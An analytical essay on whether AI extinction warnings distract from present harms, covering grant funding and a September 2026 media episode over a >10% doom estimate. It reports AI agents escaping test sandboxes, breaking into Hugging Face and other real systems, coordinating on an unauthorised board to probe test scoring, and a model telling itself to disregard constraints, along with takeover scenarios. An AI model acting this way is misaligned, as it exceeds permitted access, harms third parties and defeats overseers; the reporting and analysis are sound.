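The effect on the other ten could have been zero. Searches clearly rose for a critic and a campaign group, and clearly fell for two subjects. Perhaps reporters writing about extinction asked critics for a response, which made the critics better known but didn't lead readers to look up the harms. Four results are weak evidence, though, especially as most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI.

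Grunewald admits that his model is inaccurate. It assumes that nothing else affects interest in both subjects, but a Senate hearing could cover extinction and copyright on the same day and prompt people to search for both. It also assumes that general interest in AI affects interest in extinction and not the reverse. Suppose a frightening headline makes someone curious about AI, and a week later they look up biased algorithms. The model would attribute that search to general interest in AI, even though the headline led to it. The estimates could therefore be wrong in either direction.

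On Twitter, well-known critics gained followers at least as fast during the surge in extinction coverage as before it. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, each had a sudden jump in followers around then. All three had publicly criticised claims about AI, so some people may have followed them because of the argument over doom. A researcher who studied errors in benefit payments and stayed out of that argument wouldn't necessarily have gained followers.

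Grunewald's comparison with environmentalism is also inconclusive. Some people say nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from the loss of birds or fish, so AI ethics researchers shouldn't make that accusation about warnings of AI catastrophe. He suspects that such complaints are rare mainly because few environmentalists care only about immediate damage. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and might well deserve more attention than it gets. Deaths from it have fallen in richer countries as concern about the climate has grown, but they might have fallen faster without that concern.

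Grunewald concluded that the debate about distraction was itself a distraction. He argued that if people agreed on how likely extinction was, they would mostly agree on how much attention it deserved. This is probably true in extreme cases, since nobody would give much time to a danger they were sure was negligible. But two ministers who both put the risk at 5 per cent could still disagree about whether to employ another inspector of hiring software or another superintelligence researcher.

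### Who gets the grants

Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, think the idea that superintelligence is inevitable attracts funding. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they report that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also cite OpenAI's grants for work on superhuman systems and the British institute's Alignment Project.

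The $336 million figure comes from an overview of AI safety funding published in 2023, so it leaves out later grants. Open Philanthropy began making such grants in 2015, and much of the money must have gone out before the open letters. Safety research therefore already had a rich supporter when p(doom) became news, and the figure can't be used to show that the headlines brought in the money.

Grunewald also listed grants from two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, to three organisations that work on present harms: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the DAIR Institute. From 2019 to 2023 the grants came to about $6.8 million, a fiftieth of Open Philanthropy's total. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance between the fields, since it compares three small organisations with an entire area of research.

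The grants to those three didn't shrink when the risk of extinction became news. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 ($114,000 a year) and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its support for DAIR rose less steeply, from about $333,000 a year under a three-year grant in 2021 to $550,000 a year under a two-year grant in August 2023. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have reflected priorities from before the open letters.

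On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI's effects on the public, but did not say over how long. In October 2025, a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI. That averages $100 million a year, compared with about $42 million a year for Open Philanthropy's $336 million over roughly eight years.

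This doesn't mean that research on present harms is now better funded than AI safety research. The $500 million also covers education, culture and democracy, and the foundations might have spent some of it on those causes anyway. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has continued to fund AI safety since 2023. AI companies also pay their own staff to do safety research, and universities, regulators and courts pay for much of the work on discrimination, though that money isn't labeled as AI grants. Comparing a few foundations leaves out most of this funding.

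Within AI safety, grants for research on existential risk can also take money from work on present harms. Müller and Spielkamp give the example of chatbots that manipulate people emotionally, a current problem that alignment researchers may neglect if research on existential risk uses up much of the alignment budget. This competition is fairly direct, because the same researchers could do either job. If Open Philanthropy had not funded AI safety, though, it would more likely have spent the money on its other causes, such as farm animals, than on audits of hiring software.

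Müller and Spielkamp also worry about access to politicians. They point out that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy and held nine forums on it. The placement shows how a donor can get close to lawmakers, but the results don't suggest that the donor took over the agenda. Only one of the forums was about doomsday scenarios, and the senators' most prominent recommendation, published in May 2024, was to spend $32 billion a year on AI innovation.

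### The visibility gap

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the risks that interest governments. Most of the team worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They collected 167 academic papers about foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) and identified 14 kinds of risk and harm, which they sorted by whether they affect individuals, society or the natural world. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination.

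They contrast this literature with the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima process, an effort by the G7 group of rich democracies to agree on principles for advanced AI. In their view, both prioritized speculative catastrophes and a narrow, technical idea of safety.

Some harms are hard for governments to see. A company can measure the electricity it uses to train a model, but bad working conditions at a distant contractor that labels its data may stay hidden for years. A single biased image may seem trivial, but millions could change how people think about a community. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that policymakers prefer technical measures, which suit some risks much better than others. An official can commission a test of whether a model helps people make a virus, but no similar test would reveal whether a contractor abroad treats its workers fairly.

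The size of the gap is uncertain, because the team counted academic papers but did not analyse summit documents the same way. They also searched only for papers on the harms of foundation models, starting from a set they had chosen, so the sample can't show how researchers in general divide their attention. And the signatories at Bletchley did name bias, privacy and human rights. The criticism is more convincing when applied to what governments did next, which was to set up institutes that could test frontier models, with trained staff and procedures for that work, while leaving discrimination to existing bodies. The institutes' staff will tend to look for the dangers they know how to test.

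Müller and Spielkamp see a more basic problem than the choice of agenda. They argue that officials who count everyone who might ever live can't balance the two kinds of harm, because extinction will always outweigh the other. This is a serious objection to counting that way, but governments don't seem to do it. A government that did would hardly have signed a declaration on AI that didn't mention risk, and Newsom would have found it very hard to justify vetoing SB 1047.

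People on the other side often reply that both fields have grown. That is true of some of the funding, but growth doesn't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Suppose annual grants for work on present harms rise from $50 million to $100 million while AI safety grows even faster. The extinction debate cost the field $30 million a year if grants would otherwise have reached $130 million, but gained it the same amount if they would have reached only $70 million because fewer donors would have taken an interest in AI. The published totals would be the same either way.

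In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, announced a pledge by ten philanthropies of more than $200 million for problems that the Bletchley summit neglected. In the same speech, which she gave in London before attending the summit, she asked whether an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm doesn't face an "existential" threat of his own. The pledge could support either side of the argument over whether attention to catastrophe crowds out other problems. The summit may have helped persuade the philanthropies to commit the money, or they may have already decided to spend it and timed the announcement to coincide with the summit.

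## The "10 per cent" headlines of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, news outlets from California to China reported one researcher's p(doom). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at over 10 per cent, in reply to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned in protest. Within two days, various outlets had shortened the time frame, rounded the number or attributed the estimate to Coxon. AI researchers had been giving such estimates for years, but this time the public had spent a summer reading about AI agents that broke into other people's computers.

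### The summer's break-ins

In July OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* instead describes a single model that "went rogue".

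About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from other companies' test environments and got into real computer systems. Anthropic said the testers had deliberately run the models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards, and that misconfigured environments had partly caused the incidents. Meta also acknowledged a hack by its AI tools. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development.

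### What Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton said

Coxon posted seven messages on X on the evening of 8 September, California time. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting what others thought possible, and he gave no probability.

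*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he also didn't claim the companies' safety work was fake. He thought it was inadequate given how hard they were racing, and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

Hubinger replied within hours. The Next Web had published Stanciuc's report of the reply by 7.33 a.m. GMT on 9 September, just after midnight in California, which is probably why some outlets date the reply to Tuesday and others to Wednesday. "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He gave his own estimate as ">10% within the next decade" and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

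He later called the risk from existing models "low". He worried that AI might soon start improving itself and become far more dangerous, according to a BBC report republished by GDN Online. He did not explain how AI might kill everyone.

That day Victoria Derbyshire, a presenter on the BBC's Newsnight, asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he agreed. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes his answer at length. Hinton said humanity had never created beings that might soon be smarter than itself, and that it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1 per cent. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said, but he added that nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate. When Derbyshire repeated the 10 per cent figure and he confirmed it, she replied, "Wow... oh my God."

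| | Whose belief | Deadline | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | "The people building AI" | End of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger | His own | September 2036 | Over 10% |
| Hinton | His own | A decade, in Derbyshire's question | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |

Hinton's answer is a little inconsistent. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see why 1 per cent is foolish. About a quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave 1 per cent or less. Hinton may have meant that nobody should be so confident that the risk is small. He has also told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reported in its explainer the same day.

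### How the words changed

Several outlets shortened Hubinger's time frame. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gave the risk as over 10 per cent "this decade" in its summary, but "within the next decade" in its text. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) had the same mismatch between its subheading and its text. A CNN explainer, republished by Scripps News, opened with extinction "within the decade" but gave the period as ten years in the next paragraph.

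The word "next" makes a big difference. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over the next ten years implies about a 4.4 per cent chance by the end of 2030, while a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2030 would imply nearly 22 per cent over the ten years. Hubinger thinks today's models pose little risk, so he would presumably put the chance before 2031 even lower than 4.4 per cent.

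The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and credited both to Coxon, though the article itself attributed the number correctly. A report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), also credited the 10 per cent to Coxon, and called him a top safety researcher when he had worked on pretraining. These errors make it look as though Coxon resigned after studying the risk professionally and estimating it himself. He was describing his colleagues' fears, and had joined Anthropic only at the start of 2026, according to a Romanian report, Adevărul's *De ce se tem experții AI de dispariția omenirii*.

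The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* introduced the warning as what Hubinger's "company believes" about the next decade. Hubinger's use of "we" encouraged that reading, but he had offered the 10 per cent figure and the ten-year timeframe as his personal view. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stated explicitly that Anthropic had not officially assigned a 10 per cent probability to extinction.

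The local news site SFist dropped the words "more than" from its headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). Its summary of the story also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in Hubinger's post. Dropping "more than" matters even for such a loose estimate, because Hubinger gave only a lower limit and could have had 12 per cent in mind, or 50. Almost everyone, including Derbyshire, went on to discuss the figure as 10 per cent.

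Some coverage left out Hinton's caveat that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Newsnight's own post on X quoted the exchange from the point where Derbyshire repeats the number, after the caveat. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire’s eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) printed a transcript that begins at the same place, followed by reactions from viewers, one of whom wrote that Derbyshire's response "gave me chills". Those viewers saw a Nobel laureate appear to confirm the number, when in the full exchange he only declined to reject it. Phoenix, which got Coxon's role wrong, kept the caveat. It also reported that Hinton once thought catastrophe was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

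### Why a familiar claim became major news

Coxon's posts had over 100 million views by the next morning and 169 million by 13 September. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), wrote that the posts had reached 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns, and by paddo's count Coxon's total was 28 times his, which puts Leike's at about six million views.

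Other measures rose too. Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI had more than ten times its usual readership, a record for the page, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *America’s great AI freakout has begun*. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* cites Google data showing that searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by over 5,000 per cent from August to September. A rise that large probably means few people had searched for the phrase before. All these figures measure public interest, and the number of news stories might have risen by less or more.

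The Google figure also shows that the break-ins can't be the whole explanation for people's fear of extinction. By August, the Hugging Face break-in was public, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both admitted that their models had attacked real systems. If the break-ins alone had caused that fear, searches should already have been high that month.

They probably helped a great deal, though. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, quotes her Fortune colleague Emily Forlini, who thought the break-in had given people a tangible example of AI doing things that would be crimes if a human did them. Coxon called it a "warning shot". A documentary about AI risk by the Oscar-winning film-maker Daniel Roher came out in March, before the break-in, and had less impact than he expected. In September his friends and relatives began ringing him to ask how worried they should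 be. This is only one comparison, and a film and a resignation are different kinds of event, but it fits Forlini's explanation.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53 per cent already thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Most people who had tried chatbots also found them helpful. The main change by September 2026 was that people talked about extinction more, and perhaps took it more seriously.

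Some readers were surprised that people inside the industry felt the same way. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* describes people who assumed that researchers couldn't mean it, although some had been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s. Hubinger's reply made Coxon harder to dismiss. Coxon had just resigned and might have had a grievance, but Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, ran the team responsible for the problem and had little obvious reason to embarrass his employer. Another Anthropic employee publicly agreed with Coxon.

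But a senior insider's estimate had made news before without causing anything like this. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a more powerful man, had given a higher figure, a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". "Kill all humans" is much clearer, but the wording doesn't fully explain the difference, since the heads of three leading laboratories had signed a statement containing the word "extinction" in 2023.

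Publicity mattered as well. Coxon spoke to the Wall Street Journal and appeared on CNN on the day he resigned, which most people who leave an AI company don't do. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take him seriously, and the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel wondered on air why more people didn't. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so financial journalists had a reason to care whether an Anthropic scientist thought its product might kill people. Americans were already unhappy about data centres and worried about their jobs.

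The most likely explanation is that the break-ins made the warning believable, and Coxon and Hubinger then stated it plainly. Because these events happened at once, nobody can say how the story would have developed without the 10 per cent figure. Coxon's posts were spreading quickly before most people had seen Hubinger's, which had just over 10 million views when the BBC wrote about it. By that measure the resignation was the bigger story, though headline writers picked out the 10 per cent figure.

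### Repeating the number and asking how

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared the figure with the New York Jets' chances of reaching the play-offs. RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message* (2026) printed most of Coxon's thread with hardly any analysis, but included a reader's question about how AI could kill everyone without nuclear or biological weapons. That was a good question, and CNN put it to several specialists.

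CNN's explainer considered three ways it might happen:

- **A synthetic virus.** Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thought a superintelligent system could trick a scientist into making one. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that a design is only a small part of the work. The steps have to happen in the right order and at the right temperature, and most attempts would fail.
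- **Robots.** Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, feared robots that could build factories and more robots, because people might then be unable to switch the AI off. But Elon Musk, who wants to build such robots, has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling even the first ones.
- **Nuclear weapons.** Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that nuclear facilities are physically separate from the public internet.

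Soares thinks such details hardly matter, because a system that improves itself would find methods nobody has imagined. Khlaaf objects that a scientific claim must be possible to prove wrong. Xing accepts the appeal to unknown methods in a casual debate, but wants a chain of physical evidence before governments make laws.

The sceptics' facts show that each of these routes would be very hard for present systems, but they can't rule them out for a machine that doesn't exist yet, which is the kind Soares worries about. Still, the missing details support Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody can justify a particular number. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* likewise called the risk "completely unquantifiable", while accepting that many researchers sincerely fear it.

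The Los Angeles Times gave more space to the optimists. They argued that people had dealt with earlier threats, such as the Y2K computer bug, by fixing problems as they appeared, and that an AI would need human help to build anything in the physical world. The newspaper also used the Hugging Face break-in to explain why researchers worry about agents that pursue goals in dangerous ways.

Some reporters overcorrected for the alarm. The Wall Street Journal called the view that AI "will" lead to extinction a fringe opinion among experts. Certainty about extinction probably is a fringe opinion, but Hubinger had only said that the chance was over 10 per cent. About half the answers in AI Impacts' latest survey were at least 10 per cent, though for a broader outcome and without his deadline. A reader could easily conclude from "fringe" that hardly anyone in the field shared his concern.

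*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) instead criticised Coxon for failing to tell people what to do. In the thread quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon did suggest agreements between American laboratories on the pace of development, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. But these are ideas for laboratories and governments, and an ordinary reader can't do much with them.

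The focus on extinction may have drawn attention away from another story. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, and CBS News noted that Anthropic had disclosed this the week before. Withholding a powerful model from outside testers is a present-day issue, with an obvious question for reporters to ask a named company. The BBC mentioned it near the end of its report, introducing it with "separately". But many people read that far only because of the headline about killing all humans, so the story may have reached more people than it would have alone.

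The panic also led some businesses to look at ordinary risks. Ketryx, which sells compliance software to makers of medical devices, told the Wall Street Journal that about half its customers had raised worries about AI that week. The dangers for them were a hacked database or a mistake that led to an injection with the wrong drug. Ketryx staff decided to review all the company's risk-management systems. An executive at the cybersecurity firm Quest Software said that both the Anthropic posts and the Hugging Face attack had led customers to prepare for break-ins they used to think wouldn't happen to them. These are anecdotes from companies with something to sell, but they are the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

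### What politicians did

Some of the political response came before Hubinger's number. Members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in. According to CBS News, the act would let Congress switch off models that threaten the public. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of AI companies, asking them to pause because of catastrophic risks.

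Other measures that emerged in the same week as the 10 per cent figure had begun earlier. In California, Gavin Newsom signed two laws that week on outside checks of AI systems. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Legislators must have written both well before Coxon resigned. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into leading AI companies, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September, had started before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

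Congressional inquiries are harder to classify. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI that week, and senators of both parties questioned the company. The timing suggests that public alarm may have helped prompt this scrutiny, but the senators were asking about the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators can find out who approved a test and whether its safeguards worked much more easily than they can investigate a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

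Sanders responded to the warnings by quoting the fears of people building AI in support of a ban on superintelligence. Axios reported that he also arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". His Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit developing superintelligence until a federal regulator had set safety rules. He had asked for a pause in August, so the 10 per cent figure seems to have given him a better argument and a larger audience for something he already wanted.

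Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who had already introduced bills on AI oversight, learned of the alarm when two parents at his daughter's hockey match asked him what was going on. In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to call for an international treaty, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*. On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk with witnesses from the AI laboratories and people who had recently left them.

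The companies reacted too. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and on 12 September he called for pacing the development of the most powerful systems. Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Both men were responding to the outcry, but the break-ins had already led their companies to pause some tests. The week after Coxon resigned, OpenAI also announced more misbehaviour, including by an unreleased model that had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints". The continuing disclosures made it even harder to tell which later decisions were a response to the 10 per cent figure.

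By 14 September, Axios reported, Donald Trump had rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one it needed was a strong, smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Those are sensible precautions against another badly sealed test environment. They do less to address Hubinger's main complaint, because there is no written plan for controlling superintelligence for an auditor to inspect.

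## The dispute over whether talk of doom serves AI companies

Two days after executives signed the White House accord, Timnit Gebru accused AI's leaders of marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves. Gebru founded the DAIR Institute and co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she calls the warnings of extinction overblown and says the companies want to avoid liability under existing laws.

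Gebru and other critics make four claims, often all at once:

- talk of doom advertises how powerful the products are
- it leads to rules that suit the leading companies
- it shifts responsibility from companies to machines
- it makes people in the industry the only experts anyone listens to.

Each claim could be true without the others. A warning might put off customers, for example, but still lead the Senate to invite the person who gave it to testify.

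### Whether fear sells AI

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, thinks warnings of doom help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. In Serazio's account, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, companies hoping for trillion-dollar valuations have to sell the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could kill everyone. Buyers may reason that AI capable of that can also handle routine tasks such as answering email.

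Richard Seymour makes a similar argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. In his view, fear of AI gives people a reason to keep building it, since somebody less careful might otherwise build it first. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Gebru told the podcaster Gil Duran that billionaires spread the same message, promising utopia if "the good guys" control the machine and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

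The best-known critics mostly aren't accusing anyone of lying. Showing that a speaker is sincere doesn't refute them, because an honest warning may still attract customers. Coxon wrote in his thread, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in public and express more fear in private, The Washington Times (2026) reported. If that's right, companies understate the danger, which would count against the idea that they advertise it. But only Coxon and his former colleagues know what they said in private.

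Investors' reactions are better evidence of how talk of doom affects AI companies. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked financial analysts about the warnings two days after Coxon resigned. Naveen Sarma of S&P said that whether a company might end civilisation doesn't usually come up in his meetings with investors. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might even help, because governments and companies would have to spend money on AI to defend themselves against AI. He also said that a company wants attention before it sells shares. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said talk of doom could instead lead the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting everyone else's.

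Singh's argument works much better for hacking than for extinction. A bank may well buy a powerful model to find holes in its software before criminals do, but it's hard to see what it would buy to protect itself from a superintelligence. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* has the clearest example of a warning that is also a sales pitch, one that anyone in charge of computer security would have read as a reason to want the product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems, called it too dangerous for general release, and offered it to a few selected companies, including Apple and Amazon.

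The Straits Times column also compares Mythos with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous and later released without disaster. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which had evidence of flaws in real software. Holding a model back also costs the company money, since fewer customers can buy it.

The column suggests a psychological reason why such candour might work. Studies since the 1940s have found that speakers who admit the weak points of their argument can be more persuasive, especially to sceptical or educated people. But when Daniel O'Keefe pooled such experiments in 1999, he found that the advantage depends on answering the objection as well as raising it. With Mythos, Anthropic answered the objection by announcing a programme to repair the flaws. Hubinger, by contrast, told the public that AI might kill everyone and that his company didn't yet have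 a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Companies also don't seem to rely on doom in their paid advertising. Serazio has studied more than seventy AI commercials and describes themes that include efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The adverts show AI organising a book club or helping with a eulogy. Fear hasn't made the public fond of AI either. Salon (2026) cites a Pew poll in which 16 per cent of Americans expected AI to be good for society and 40 per cent expected it to be bad. But people can buy things they dislike, and AI companies' main customers are businesses.

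Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, says that if the warnings were a marketing campaign, they were "a massive failure". Politicians were using them to call for hearings and pauses on building data centres just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed to grow fast enough to justify their valuations. He thinks the whistleblowers gain instead, because they can expect podcast invitations, book deals and jobs with groups that oppose the companies, though he adds that this doesn't make them wrong.

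Kantrowitz is right about the political damage, but he doesn't quite answer Serazio, because an advertisement can impress investors and anger voters at the same time. It is also hard to separate the harm done by the warnings from the harm done by the break-ins, since the senators who questioned OpenAI were asking about Hugging Face.

TechCrunch's editors disagreed about this dispute on one of their programmes, which a Chinese news site summarised in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (凤凰网, 2026). Kirsten Korosec thought companies might be showing off unintentionally when they disclose their models' escapes and strange behaviour. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents didn't look like polished publicity, and that the companies didn't seem to him to fully understand their own models. O'Kane's reading seems more likely for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had to explain it to another company,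 the Senate and the public, and could have demonstrated the same skills in a properly sealed test.

Share sales should be a good test of the claim that warnings of doom are marketing, but critics interpret them in incompatible ways. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public within a fortnight. That looks like a sales pitch, or at least hypocrisy. Then Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares in 2026 because of safety concerns. Gebru told Duran that executives had stepped up the rhetoric because of the coming share sales and were now using it "as an excuse not to IPO". If selling shares and not selling them both show that the warnings are self-serving, nothing the companies do could count against the claim.

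Judge offers a more precise theory in *Las advertencias interesadas de las empresas de IA*. OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade shareholders that they are worth $2 trillion to $3 trillion each, and persuade lenders that they can stop spending so much. They tell shareholders that AI will replace workers and take a share of company payrolls, and tell lenders that existential risk is a reason to limit further investment in computing. This could explain why a company might welcome a slowdown that Kantrowitz regards as a disaster for it. The theory could be tested by checking whether the companies cite safety to lenders as the reason for spending less, and whether their spending does fall. Even then, the warnings might not be self-interested, because a company that was sincerely frightened would do the same.

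### Two accusations of regulatory capture

"Regulatory capture" means that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Gebru accuses AI companies of it, and so does David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump on AI. Gebru thinks the companies want weak rules that they can enforce themselves, while Sacks thinks Anthropic wants strict rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. In October 2025, he accused the company of using fear to capture regulators. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS News Hour in September 2026 that this was still a common complaint from people like Sacks.

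Strict rules can help big companies. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.025 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. The best evidence that an AI company wanted such an advantage is Altman's testimony to the Senate in May 2023, when he proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. But he wanted to spare smaller companies, and two years later he told senators that making companies get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

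The companies' positions on particular bills fit Sacks's theory poorly. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, but that law's most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company trying to burden start-ups would probably not have backed a law that exempts them from most of its requirements. Anthropic may still have benefited, since it already published the kind of safety plan that the law now requires from its large competitors.

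The industry is also funding both sides of the debate over regulation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million. The network campaigns against strict state laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Most of this money comes from people who think the dangers are exaggerated, and they are using it to prevent the rules that doom talk is supposed to produce.

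Gebru's version has more support. The White House accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, which is close to the self-policing she describes. But *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, as well as Dario Amodei, among the guests at the signing. Huang has complained publicly about doom talk. Companies that warn of extinction and companies that don't were happy with the same weak agreement, so the warnings probably didn't produce it. Trump had also rejected compulsory guardrails two weeks earlier.

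Her point about existing laws is a good one. Derek Mobley's claim against Workday relies on a 1967 age-discrimination law, so he didn't need Congress to pass a new one about AI. A legislator who thinks of AI as an unprecedented form of intelligence may forget that ordinary rules about discrimination, negligence and fraud already apply to it. But a voluntary accord can't repeal those rules, and California's discrimination law still applies to companies covered by SB 53.

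Some of the people who talk most about extinction want laws that no AI company would choose. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would stop the leading companies' main project. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026), Bender, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" with Gebru and others, and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticise him for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They may be right that Sanders has chosen the wrong subject, but his proposed ban suggests that talk of doom does not reliably serve the companies.

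### Blaming the machine

Gebru has been making the argument about responsibility since at least 2023, when she told Fortune that the idea of a language model thinking for itself "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool". A company can then say that the tool is very powerful and nobody knows what it will do. Her reply was "it's you that's the problem". The computer scientist Talia Ringer made the same complaint in a September 2026 opinion article for Truthout about companies that evade responsibility for what they have built.

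Seymour also argues that a language model is a fixed function with no more inner goals than a thermostat. Researchers may, for convenience, call regular patterns in its behaviour "goals", but he thinks criti-hype depends on treating those patterns as real desires that could produce new ones, such as a desire to avoid being switched off.

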